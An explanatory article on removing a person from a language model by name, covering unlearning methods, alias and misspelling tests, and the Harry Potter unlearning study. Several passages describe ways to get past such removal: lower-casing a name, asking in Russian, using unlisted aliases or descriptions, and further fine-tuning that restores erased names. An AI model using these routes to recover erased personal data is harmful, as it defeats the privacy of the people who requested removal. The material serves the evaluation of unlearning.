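# Aliases, descriptions and reverse questions after a person is removed from a language model by name

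## How removing a person by name is supposed to work

Large language models learn from text that is partly about people, so they can state where a person was born, whom they married or what they do for a living. Since 2018, Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "right to erasure", has let individuals demand, with exceptions, that companies delete their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the right's application to trained models as still under discussion. The technical response is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, have in mind a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to stop answering questions about them.

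Requests like that one usually start from a name, and so do the methods used to carry them out. Name-targeted removal is any method that engineers train, fit or trigger on a person's usual name to make a model stop giving information about that person. But a question can also identify the person by a nickname, a relative, a job or a book they wrote. Whether name-targeted removal also blocks answers to those questions depends partly on how the model processes the name internally.

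### From a name to a fact

Before a model processes a sentence, software cuts the text into tokens, short strings from a fixed list. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has about 50,000 tokens in its list and splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into four: "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". Each token becomes a list of numbers, which the model passes through a stack of layers (48 in the largest GPT-2). A token's numbers after a given layer are called its activations. Each layer changes the activations using an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP part, a small neural network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activations into a probability for every possible next token.

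Information moves only from left to right, so the last token of a name is the first place where the whole name is available. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found that the model's internal state at this token strongly affects whether it recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements three times each, once normally, once with random noise on the subject's name, and once with the noise but with a single internal state restored to its value from the normal run. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came through the MLP parts of the middle layers.

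Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out what happens next by cutting connections inside GPT-2 and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Their account has three steps:

1. The early layers enrich the last name token with facts about the person. At "Joe Montana", the activations in GPT-J point to words such as "quarterback", "NFL" and "retired". When the researchers cancelled the early MLP updates in GPT-2, the share of such related words fell by about 88%.
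2. The relation in the question ("was born in") travels to the final token.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to read the one requested fact out of the enriched name token. Blocking the final token's view of the name at those layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

The enriched pattern at the name is called the subject representation. Geva and colleagues tested this account only on questions that the models already answered correctly, and in GPT-2 they found that attention read out the answer in 68% of them. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-type models but finds facts concentrated more in attention in models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family. The component that holds the facts evidently varies between models, but removal methods rely on the simpler point that the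 tokens of the name start the look-up.

### Three places to intervene

Filtering outside the model takes the fewest resources. An input filter scans each prompt for the person's name and, on a match, blocks the prompt or adds an instruction to refuse. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes adding an instruction as low in overhead and possibly vulnerable to attack. The model still holds every fact about the person, and a prompt that leaves out the name doesn't trigger a filter that looks for it. Developers can replace the string match with a trained classifier, which may catch more wordings, but which ones it catches depends on its training examples. An output filter that looks for the name will stop an answer that consists of the name but let through one that gives only the person's birthplace.

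Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, changes the model itself. It needs a forget set, the material to be unlearned, and usually a retain set, the material whose knowledge must survive. The oldest recipe is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards. For questions $x$ with correct answers $y$ in the forget set, and a model that gives $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, it minimises

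$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

A logarithm has no floor, so the training never finishes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that it goes on pushing at full strength after the answer has gone, until the model produces gibberish. Their replacement, NPO, borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers; NPO keeps only the worse ones. With $r = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, the answer's probability now relative to its probability in the original model, the loss is

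$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. That factor is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable, so the push dies away. Refusal training takes another approach and raises the probability of a substitute answer such as "I don't know". Engineers commonly add a term for the retain set to any of these losses.

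All three losses are averages over the questions in the forget set, and those questions tend to contain the name. TOFU, the benchmark of Maini and colleagues, has 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. GPT-4 wrote the pairs and was instructed to put the author's full name in the question. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) still uses its forget sets of 2, 10 and 20 authors. Entity-level unlearning targets everything a model knows about one person or thing, but even there, according to Qiu and colleagues, researchers usually turn the request into a set of sample texts about the target. The losses include no term for questions without the name. A model could reach a low loss by refusing whenever certain name tokens occur, and any effect on other questions would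 be a by-product. Maini and colleagues warned that unlearning might change outputs only around a particular query.

The third place is the subject representation. Meng and colleagues built ROME as a research tool for replacing one fact with another. It treats one MLP layer as a store of keys and values. The key is the activation at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over 50 short random lead-ins, and the edit writes a new value under that key. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Ito and colleagues, 2025) targets everything the model knows about a person. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into many separate components, to find components that respond to familiar names and others that respond to made-up ones. It then trains the model until the activation at the last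 token of the target's name resembles that of an unknown person's name. The training input is the name alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a cap on damage to other knowledge, this reduced correct answers about 100 real people from 81.1% to 46.8%; gradient ascent under the same cap got no lower than 65.5%.

This method depends on the name most directly, because the edit applies to the activations that the name's tokens produce. A question that refers to the person without the name produces different activations, so the edit carries over only if the model reaches a similar internal state another way. The family-relations tests, discussed later, examine whether it does.

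### Five routes to one invented person

Suppose a model has learned about a novelist, Teodora Valmesk. She was born in Tartu, wrote *The Tin Cartographer*, publishes verse as Dora Quill and is the mother of a cellist, Ruben Aske. Every string that refers to her is a surface form. Her canonical name is the standard one, "Teodora Valmesk", which would usually be the title of her Wikipedia article. An alias is any other name for her, such as "Dora Quill". A route is a kind of question that can get the model to produce her name or a fact about her.

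| Route | Question | Answer sought |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Where was Teodora Valmesk born? | Tartu |
| Alias | Where was Dora Quill born? | Tartu |
| Descriptive | Where was the author of *The Tin Cartographer* born? | Tartu |
| Relational | Where was the mother of the cellist Ruben Aske born? | Tartu |
| Reverse | Which novelist was born in Tartu and wrote *The Tin Cartographer*? | Teodora Valmesk |

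A filter on Valmesk's canonical name would catch only the first question. A misspelling such as "Teodora Valmesc" is not an alias, but it similarly tests whether removal carries over to another string for the same person. The descriptive question uses a descriptive reference, a phrase that identifies her without using any of her names. In both the descriptive and relational questions, the model has to work out internally that the person is Valmesk before it can find her birthplace, which makes her the bridge entity.

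The reverse question needs separate treatment because the name is now the answer. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in one direction, and that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the reverse statement, so changing both takes two edits. Removal could therefore leave the reverse direction unchanged. The model may also have been unable to answer the reverse question before the removal, since models trained on "A is B" often fail when given B and asked for A, a failure known as the reversal curse.

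### Scoring the routes

That possibility is why one measurement after removal is not enough. Recall on a route is the share of its questions that the model answers correctly, and a tester needs it both before and after. These figures for Valmesk are invented:

| Route | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90% | 2% |
| Alias | 80% | 5% |
| Descriptive | 70% | 66% |
| Relational | 60% | 4% |
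| Reverse | 20% | 3% |
| Average | 64% | 16% |

The average falls by three quarters, but anyone who knows the novel's title can still get the author's birthplace about two times in three, almost as often as before. The average also depends on the mix of questions. If direct questions made up 80% of the test and each other route made up 5%, the same model would score 5.5% after removal, and the route through the novel's title would be hard to detect from the average.

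Someone looking for Valmesk can try each route and keep the one that works, so the relevant measure of her privacy is recall on the worst route, the one with the highest recall after removal. Here it is 66%. The highest of five noisy figures tends to be too high, and on a route with 20 questions a single lucky guess adds five points. Asking more questions per route would reduce this error. The "before" column helps readers avoid overestimating how much was removed. The model scored only 20% on reverse questions before removal, so its 3% afterwards is weaker evidence of thorough removal than it first appears.

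### Suppression, removal and the retrained model

Even if recall is low on every route, the knowledge may not be gone. Suppression blocks an answer but leaves the knowledge in the model. A filter always works this way, and fine-tuning can too. Yamashita and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B until, in most cases, it answered none of the test questions about a person correctly. Yet the share of related words at the last token of the name, averaged over 20 people, had hardly changed. The model was still assembling the facts but no longer giving them in its answers.

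Their own edit lowered that share substantially. This is good evidence that the name no longer calls up the facts, but weaker evidence that the facts have left the model, because the measurement tests only the name. An edit that cut the link between "Teodora Valmesk" and her biography would pass even if "Dora Quill" still called up the biography.

The usual standard for full removal is a model retrained from scratch on everything except the forget set. That model would have no information about Valmesk, so it would have to decline or guess however the question identifies her. Some guesses would be right, if only because her surname looks Estonian and Tartu is a reasonable guess, so the target for recall should be the retrained model's score, not zero. Maini and colleagues could make this comparison because the authors in their dataset are fictitious and enter the model only through fine-tuning.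 They trained a second copy without the forget set and compared how strongly each copy favoured true answers over false ones. Retraining a large commercial model to remove a real person is usually too expensive, so Yamashita and colleagues use made-up names as a substitute.

Even the retrained model is an imperfect standard. Bogen and colleagues point out that it may still infer something private about a person, such as a health condition, from what it has learned about similar people and from details the user supplies. Someone also has to decide which texts to leave out. Yamashita and colleagues define the forget set as the texts that contain the target's name, and concede that this can miss texts that are about the target but don't contain the name. A profile of "Dora Quill, born in Tartu" would stay in the training data, so a model retrained from scratch could still answer the alias question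 correctly.

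## Nicknames and misspellings: the RedirectQA experiment

Removing "Teodora Valmesk" is more likely to affect "Dora Quill" if the model already recalls the same facts from both names. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how often models do this. Their dataset, RedirectQA, pairs two questions about the same fact, one with the canonical name and one with a variant. They tested intact models, so their results show what models can recall from a variant before any removal.

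### One fact, two names

The variants come from Wikipedia redirects, which forward a reader from one page title to another. For example, "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" redirects to the article on Stevie Wonder. Wikipedia labels many redirects by type, such as birth name or misspelling, and Nishida and colleagues chose 33 labels that mark a different name for the same thing. They left out labels such as "from books", because a book's title can redirect to its author, as *The Tin Cartographer* might to Valmesk.

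The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of statements such as "J. M. Coetzee, place of birth, Cape Town". The researchers used 16 kinds of relation and dropped names that could refer to more than one entry. This left 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of canonical name and variant, in three classes:

| Class | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 8,667 | "Jack Back" for David Guetta |
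| Spelling variants | 4,928 | "J M Coetzee" for J. M. Coetzee |
| Typical errors | 2,884 | "Stan Covaleski" for Stan Coveleski |

The classes overlap slightly because a redirect can have several labels. Typical errors include 978 misspellings, 1,005 wrong capitalisations and 974 wrong names, such as "Christian Ronaldo". The pairs cover organisations and other things as well as people, and the results are grouped by type of variant, with no separate score for people.

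The 13 models were four sizes of Pythia, two of OpenSciRef, four of OLMo 2, and one each of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-4o-mini. Each question followed 15 worked examples about other relations. An answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted name for the right object, so "soccer" and "association football" could both pass.

Nishida and colleagues call a pair consistent if the model gets both questions right or both wrong. A model with no knowledge would be perfectly consistent by that definition, so they report separately on pairs where the model answered the canonical question correctly and pairs where it didn't. The first group matters more for removal because it contains the facts that a test with the canonical name would find.

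### Which variants keep the answer

Pythia-12B gave David Guetta's occupation as "DJ" but answered "actor" for his pseudonym, Jack Back. It gave Coetzee's birthplace as Cape Town with or without the full stops in his initials. A one-letter misspelling of the baseball player Stan Coveleski's name led the model to call him an actor. The model sometimes did better with the variant than with the canonical name. It answered "baseball" for José García Castro's sport but correctly answered "soccer" for Pepillo II, the same man.

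Across the 13 models, results were most consistent for spelling variants and least consistent for alternative names and abbreviations, with typical errors generally in between. Among alternative names and abbreviations, initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard, while long forms of a name did better, possibly because they keep some of the same words. Larger models within a family tended to be more consistent, but even GPT-4o-mini and the instruction-tuned models changed some answers. A second wording of the questions produced much the same pattern.

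A preliminary test gives a sense of scale. Nishida and colleagues added redirects to PopQA, an older set of factual questions, and ran Pythia-12B on 14,489 pairs:

| | Canonical question right | Canonical question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Variant question right | 4,285 | 608 |
| Variant question wrong | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The outcome changed in 23.7% of pairs, which understates how unreliable the variants were, because the 6,775 pairs that the model got wrong under both names count as consistent. Of the 7,106 pairs it got right under the canonical name, it got 39.7% wrong under the variant. These numbers come from one fairly weak model and a mix of variants that the researchers had not yet balanced, so the share could be quite different for another model or for questions about people alone.

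### How a wrong letter changes the input

A typing error can change a name's tokens more than a reader would expect. The usual tokenisation method keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which might become "un", "h" and "appiness". A familiar surname may be a single token, but with an extra letter it is probably missing from the token list, so it is split into several. Changing a capital letter can also change the tokens, because "Challenger" and "challenger" are different strings.

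A model can often recover a word that has been split into unfamiliar pieces. Kaplan and colleagues took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and split them artificially, for instance "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer they checked whether the activations at the last piece were closer to the original word than to any other token in its vocabulary. This was true of more than 80% of words at the best layer, and of 93.2% in at least one layer. When they introduced typing errors by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, these figures fell to about 40% and 66%.

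Kaplan and colleagues describe the repair as a look-up in an "inner lexicon". Attention first copies information from a word's earlier tokens to its last one, and the MLP layers then add a pattern for the whole word. The lexicon also includes many words that are always split into several tokens. When the researchers inserted the activations from such a word's last token into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word, it succeeded for 77.4% of these words with activations from at least one layer.

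Where a word is split into tokens can matter as much as its spelling. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split "advanced" in two ways. After "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 7B predicted sensible next words such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word. This model starts combining tokens into words in layer 1, counting from zero. Across 12 models, this process was concentrated in the first 6–30% of layers.

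Both studies mainly concern ordinary words, and Busigin and Pinter tested only words with a single-token form. Personal names probably go through a similar process, since *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that early layers also combine the tokens of names such as "Beats Music". If so, and if an edit like ROME works at a single layer, a misspelled name should trigger the edit when the model repairs the name before that layer, but might not when the model repairs it later.

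The alias "Dora Quill" is correctly spelled, but its tokens contain no clue to "Teodora Valmesk", so the model can connect the two names only through something it learned in training.

### Shared facts or separate copies

Consistent answers don't prove that two names lead to the same stored fact. A model could have learned Coetzee's birthplace once from texts with "J. M. Coetzee" and again from texts with "J M Coetzee", and removing one copy might then leave the other. Nishida and colleagues looked for evidence that names share a stored fact in the training data of the three model families whose data are public. They used entity-linking software, which matches names in a text to Wikipedia entries, to count how often each person or thing appeared under any name and how often it appeared under the exact name in the question.

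If a model stored facts separately for each name, only the second count should predict accuracy. The two counts are correlated, so the researchers put both on a logarithmic scale and computed partial correlations. These measure how strongly one count is related to accuracy after removing what the other count can explain linearly.

| Model | Canonical: all names | Canonical: exact name | Variant: all names | Variant: exact name |
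|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.161 | −0.050 | 0.091 | 0.070 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.124 | −0.008 | 0.114 | 0.051 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.141 | −0.013 | 0.124 | 0.066 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OpenSciRef 0.4B | 0.197 | −0.084 | 0.133 | 0.080 |
| OpenSciRef 1.7B | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.182 | −0.069 | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.127 | −0.010 | 0.120 | 0.106 |
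| OLMo 2 13B | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 | 0.111 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.113 | −0.032 | 0.065 | 0.114 |

The total count across all of an entity's names helped predict accuracy in every model, for both canonical names and variants. This is hard to explain if a model stores facts separately for each name. For variants, the count of the exact name usually mattered as well, and in the two largest OLMo 2 models it mattered slightly more than the total. The total still helped when the researchers kept only variants that occurred more than ten times in the training data.

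The evidence for sharing is modest. None of the correlations reaches 0.2, so neither count explains more than about 4% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The linking software also misses some mentions, and errors in counting rare names would make the exact name look less important than it is. The analysis left out every name the software never found in the training data, possibly including the most obscure aliases.

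The researchers also asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names refer to the same thing, with prompts such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It accepted only 33.4% of true pairs and rejected 71.1% of false ones, for an average accuracy of 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even for spelling variants, the class with the most consistent answers, it accepted just 30.5% of true pairs. A model can evidently use a variant to find a fact without being able to confirm that the two names refer to the same thing. An auditor checking which aliases still work should therefore ask for facts, since asking the model whether it recognises the alias could miss many of them.

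### What removal might leave behind

The PopQA numbers allow a rough estimate of how much would remain after a removal by name. If a removal method blocked every correct answer under the canonical name but did not affect the variants, Pythia-12B would still answer 4,893 of the 14,489 variant questions correctly, or 34%, compared with 49% under the canonical name before removal. If the method also blocked the variant wherever the model had answered correctly under both names, 608 correct answers would remain, or 4%.

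Anyone who decides what to remove by asking about the canonical name would miss those 608 facts, because the model appears not to know them under that name. Some of the correct answers are probably lucky guesses. "Soccer" is a reasonable guess for any unknown athlete, so the Pepillo II example may be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

Where a real removal would fall between 4% and 34% depends on the variant. Removal should spread most easily to small spelling changes, since models usually give the same answers for them. Pseudonyms and initialisms are more likely to keep working after removal, but the model recalls fewer facts through them even before it. The greatest risk is probably an alias that appears often in the training data in its own right, such as a stage name better known than the legal name. These predictions come from models that have had nothing removed. If fine-tuning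 only teaches the model to refuse when it sees the name's tokens, even a variant that had always given the same answers as the name could still retrieve the facts.

### Aliases after an edit

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether an edit made under one name for a subject also holds under the subject's aliases. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers edits that add or replace a fact. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. In the subject-aliasing test, the researchers then ask for the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson and check whether the model gives the new answer. The aliases come from Wikidata.

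They applied ROME and two other editing methods, MEMIT and MEND, to models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They also tried putting the new fact in the prompt of an unedited model. The alias score was at least 86.8% in every setting, and GPT-3 with the fact in its prompt scored 100% on all three sets of facts. Scores were much lower for other consequences of an edit. GPT-J edited with ROME, for instance, scored 5.5% on facts that followed logically from edits about popular subjects.

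The test favours aliases that already work, so its high scores are less encouraging for removal by editing than they seem. Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. For GPT-2 and recent facts, that left 29% of the test questions. The high scores therefore apply to names through which the model could already recall facts. Some aliases also share words with the canonical name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" does, which may make it easier for the edit to carry over.

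Later results vary more. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 edits about popular subjects. Two newer methods, AlphaEdit and SUIT, scored 100% on aliases, but MEMIT scored 13.1%. MEMIT also scored only 7.4% on keeping other valid answers, so its edits may have damaged the model more generally. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still uses the alias test.

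An edited model can fail an alias question by repeating the old fact, declining to answer or producing something else. Only the first is a privacy leak, because it reveals what the edit was supposed to replace. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures from across the whole benchmark for each of three models edited with ROME. They found the old answer in 20.5% to 27% of these failures but don't give a separate figure for aliases, where the share could be higher or lower.

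### A method that reacts to a capital letter

A removal method can depend closely on one string, as an experiment in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* shows. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B to forget the 1986 Challenger disaster. One of their methods, RMU, pushes the model's activations on the forget set in a random direction. The forget set here contained only direct questions that named the topic.

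Peleg and colleagues then asked ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", such as which American carmaker produces the muscle car of that name. The RMU model answered all ten with gibberish. When they changed the word to "challenger", its answers were readable but often wrong, though it correctly named Dodge as the carmaker. They conclude that the model had learned a filter tied to the capitalised form. Another method, JensUn, which trains a model to reply "No idea", showed a weaker version of the effect. "No" appeared in six of the ten answers when the word was capitalised and in two when it was lower-case.

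If RMU reacted to a person's name in the same way, typing it in lower case might be enough to avoid the block. The ten questions don't establish that, because none of them asked for a fact about the disaster. Lower case can also make it harder for an intact model to recall a fact. The original Llama correctly named HMS Challenger as the ship behind the name "Challenger Deep", but answered "Trieste" when the question had "challenger Deep". The lower-case question therefore also needs to be scored before removal.

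Neither RippleEdits nor the Challenger experiment covers misspelled names of people after unlearning. RedirectQA's misspellings would suit such a test. Researchers could ask the model both questions in a pair, remove the person by canonical name, and ask both again.

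## Replacing names in training text: the Harry Potter model

One way to make removal cover a person's aliases is to list them all and replace each one in the training text. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried this on Meta's Llama 2 7B, with the Harry Potter novels as the target. They replaced names and other distinctive terms in the novels, recorded how the model continued the altered text, and trained it to continue the original text in the same way. According to MediaPost, Russinovich told Bloomberg that they chose these books because almost anyone could think of a question to test the result. Other researchers later adapted the method to real people.

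### Estimating what a model without the books would predict

Eldan and Russinovich first considered gradient ascent, but they give two examples of why it works badly here. If the text is "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising "Harry" mostly makes the model worse at handling the phrase "my name is". After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", penalising "Ron" only makes the model predict "Hermione" instead. At each position, the model needs a suitable alternative, which is the word that a model not trained on the books would have predicted. Eldan and Russinovich call this the generic prediction and estimate it in two ways.

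The first way uses a reinforced model, a copy of Llama 2 that they trained further on the books. This copy produces Harry Potter material with very little prompting. It continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, for example, though nothing in the prompt refers to the books. Before a language model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. A token whose logit is higher in the reinforced model probably has something to do with the books, so the method lowers it:

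$$s_t = o_t - \alpha \max(0,\; r_t - o_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the generic score of token $t$, and $o_t$ and $r_t$ are its logits in the original and the reinforced model. The maximum sets negative differences to zero. The factor $\alpha$ controls how strongly the method lowers a token's score, and Eldan and Russinovich set it to 5. The token with the highest generic score becomes the training target.

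In an invented example, the original model reads "Harry went back to class, where he saw" and gives logits of 12 for "Ron", 11 for "Hermione" and 9 for "his". If the reinforced model gives 13, 12.5 and 8, the generic scores are 7, 3.5 and 9, and "his" becomes the target. But if the extra training raises "Hermione" to 13 and lowers "Ron" to 11.5, "Ron" still has a generic score of 12 and remains the target. Eldan and Russinovich point out this weakness, and also that further training barely changes a word's score when the original model already gives that word a probability close to 1.

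Their second method replaces the terms themselves. They gave GPT-4 random passages and asked it to list expressions peculiar to the books, each with a generic substitute. The combined list had about 1,500 of these expressions, called anchor terms. "Harry" became "Jon", "Ron" became "Tom", "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". The original model then processes the altered text, and its predictions approximate those of a model that hasn't learned about the characters.

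The final procedure combines the two. For an original passage $b$ and its altered version $b'$, the target is the token $t$ with the highest value of

$$o_t(b') - \alpha \max\left(0,\; r_t(b) - o_t(b')\right).$$

Fine-tuning then uses the original passage as input and these targets as the correct answers. The aim is to break the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic" while leaving both terms in the model's vocabulary.

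### One sentence by hand

With the substitutes above, "Harry ran back to Hogwarts to find Ron" becomes "Jon ran back to Mystic Academy to find Tom." Two positions show what the model learns. The targets are invented but plausible.

| Input during training | Altered text that supplies the target | Original next word | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry ran back to | Jon ran back to | Hogwarts | the |
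| Harry ran back to Hogwarts to find | Jon ran back to Mystic Academy to find | Ron | his |

The target is the original model's most likely next token after the altered text, excluding any token that the reinforced model makes more likely, so it isn't automatically the substitute "Tom". Because the input keeps all the original names, the model learns to give an ordinary continuation even after a prompt full of Harry Potter terms.

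Replacing names can teach the model inconsistencies when a name is repeated. In "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the altered text makes "Jon" the obvious last word, so the model would learn that a boy called Harry introduces himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich saw such inconsistencies in practice. Within each block of 512 tokens, they therefore count a listed term towards the loss only the first time it appears, and they lower the logits of substitutes for terms that have already appeared.

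The procedure matches strings, so it replaces a surname or nickname only if that name has its own entry in the list. If the list contains "Harry" but not "Potter", then "Potter ran back to" stays unchanged, and the original model may well predict "Hogwarts" next. If the list replaces "Harry" with "Jon" and "Potter" with, say, "Smith", a passage that uses both names becomes a story about two people, Jon and Smith. The published procedure has no step that links two names for one character.

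Some passages, such as "The scar on his", identify Harry without any listed term. Replacement leaves them unchanged, so only the reinforced model can change their training targets. That model continues the phrase with "forehead", so the formula would make "forehead" a less likely target. Because the reinforced model doesn't depend on a list of names, it is the part of the method most likely to affect descriptive references.

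### Results on the original tests

The forget set contained 2.1 million tokens from the books and another million from synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. Eldan and Russinovich say in their abstract that fine-tuning took about one GPU hour, but elsewhere they give roughly 30 minutes on four A100 processors, which would be two GPU hours. Pretraining Llama 2 7B took more than 184,000 GPU hours.

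They used two familiarity scores to measure how much the model still knew about the books. The first rated the model's answers to 300 prompts that GPT-4 had written from passages in the books, counting details unique to the books five times as much as general wizard themes. The second was the average probability that the model gave to distinctive words after 30 of these prompts. They also used seven standard benchmarks to measure damage to other abilities; three of those benchmarks appear here.

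| Test | Before | After 120 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity in answers | 0.290 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity in next-word probabilities | 0.244 | 0.006 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.440 | 0.414 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 0.577 | 0.557 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 0.663 | 0.657 |

When asked who Harry Potter is, the new model described a British actor, writer and director. It completed the prompt "Ron and Hermione went" by sending them to the park to play basketball. The model made up an answer to the first question, where one might expect it to decline. If the removed name belonged to a real person, such false answers would be a separate problem.

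Some prompts contained no character's name, such as "In the Defense against the Dark Arts class, he felt the scar on his". The probability of the first token of "forehead" fell from 100% to 19%, and that of "hand" rose to 62%. So the effect carried over to some descriptions, although 19% is much higher than the average of 0.6% in the table. The published scores combine prompts with and without names, so we can't tell from them how much weaker the effect was without names.

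Neither part of the method did as well alone. With only the reinforced model, familiarity fell much less, and the model still correctly completed basic prompts about Harry's best friends. With only the anchor terms, Eldan and Russinovich could match the full method's low familiarity score, but the WinoGrande score fell to 0.61 and the HellaSwag score to 0.54.

They also found leaks. The new model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools, though it credited the school to a "Harry Hex" series, and it still supplied "Mudblood" as the insult for wizards with non-magical parents. They judged that the leaks contained only what someone could learn from Wikipedia without reading the novels. They suspected the leaks came from training data about merchandise, the theme park and other things outside the books, which their forget set didn't cover.

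### Why nobody can show that the list is complete

That explanation suggests that a list of terms can miss names or spellings the model has learned. Eldan and Russinovich had no access to Llama 2's training data, so they could collect terms only from the texts they had. For the invented novelist Teodora Valmesk, a developer might list "Teodora Valmesk", "Valmesk" and "Dora Quill", all taken from her Wikipedia page. The model may also have learned "Teo V." from old forum posts and the Cyrillic spelling of her name from a Russian newspaper.

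A tester who finds no missing terms has little evidence that the list is complete, because people can always coin another nickname or misspell the name in a new way. Descriptions are even harder to list, since anyone can write a new one from any combination of facts about the person. Asking the model which names refer to the same person is also unreliable, as Nishida and colleagues found with Pythia-12B. Building the forget set automatically, which a later section covers, may catch more names, but testers still couldn't be sure that none is missing.

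A longer list also does more damage if its terms are ordinary. "Quidditch" hardly occurs outside Harry Potter, so replacing it everywhere does little damage. Eldan and Russinovich say the books' distinctive names and expressions may have helped their method. They expect non-fiction and textbooks to be harder because they have fewer unique terms and more abstract ideas. They don't discuss private individuals, but removing them involves much of the same difficulty. A man called Mark Hill shares both names with thousands of people and with common English words, and his home town and employer are part of many other facts that the model should keep.

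GPT-4's prior knowledge of the Harry Potter books also helped it pick out the terms. It would have far less knowledge of a private person's nicknames. Eldan and Russinovich report that preliminary experiments without this prior knowledge still worked to some extent, and they suggest using word frequency to find unusual sequences. This method could easily miss a nickname such as "Mark" or "Teo".

### What other people got out of the model

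Eldan and Russinovich released the model and invited people to look for remaining knowledge. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, ran ten short trials on a home computer. Two answers mentioned Harry Potter explicitly and two others came close. In the best-known answer, the model correctly explained that a "muggle" is a person without magic in the Harry Potter series, but named Terry Pratchett as the author. It had earlier answered the same question with a "Harry Harris" series by Jasper Fforde. When given the phrase "he who shall not be named", which is close to a standard way of referring to the villain Voldemort, the model produced a character called "Voldemar Grunther".

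Descriptions worked less well in these trials. Asked about a boy who survived an attack by an evil wizard, the model told a story about a ten-year-old called Jack on a camping trip. Shostack explains in *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that such descriptions were too generic. He had also misremembered the usual phrase, which is "the boy who lived". In a later trial outside the original ten, he told the model about a man in the UK whose life was ridiculous because his name was Harry Potter, and asked what the problem was. The model replied that the man shared his name with the hero of J.K. Rowling's series.

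Ten trials are too few to estimate a leak rate, and Shostack didn't put the same questions to the original Llama 2, so the failed descriptions may be weak evidence about unlearning. One clear answer is still enough to show that some knowledge remained. The muggle answer also matters for privacy because a model can give a correct fact about someone while getting another detail wrong. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) lists similar mixtures from the released model, which placed Lily Potter in a "Harry R. Potter" series by an invented author. A test that looked only for "J.K. Rowling" would count that answer as successful unlearning.

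Questions in Russian got round the removal more completely. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that they easily brought out facts about the series, including Rowling's authorship. The English list missed the Cyrillic forms of the names, though the change of language itself may also have played a part.

More training can also bring names back. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that a model unlearned with this method could produce "Hermione Granger" again after further training on passages that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger".

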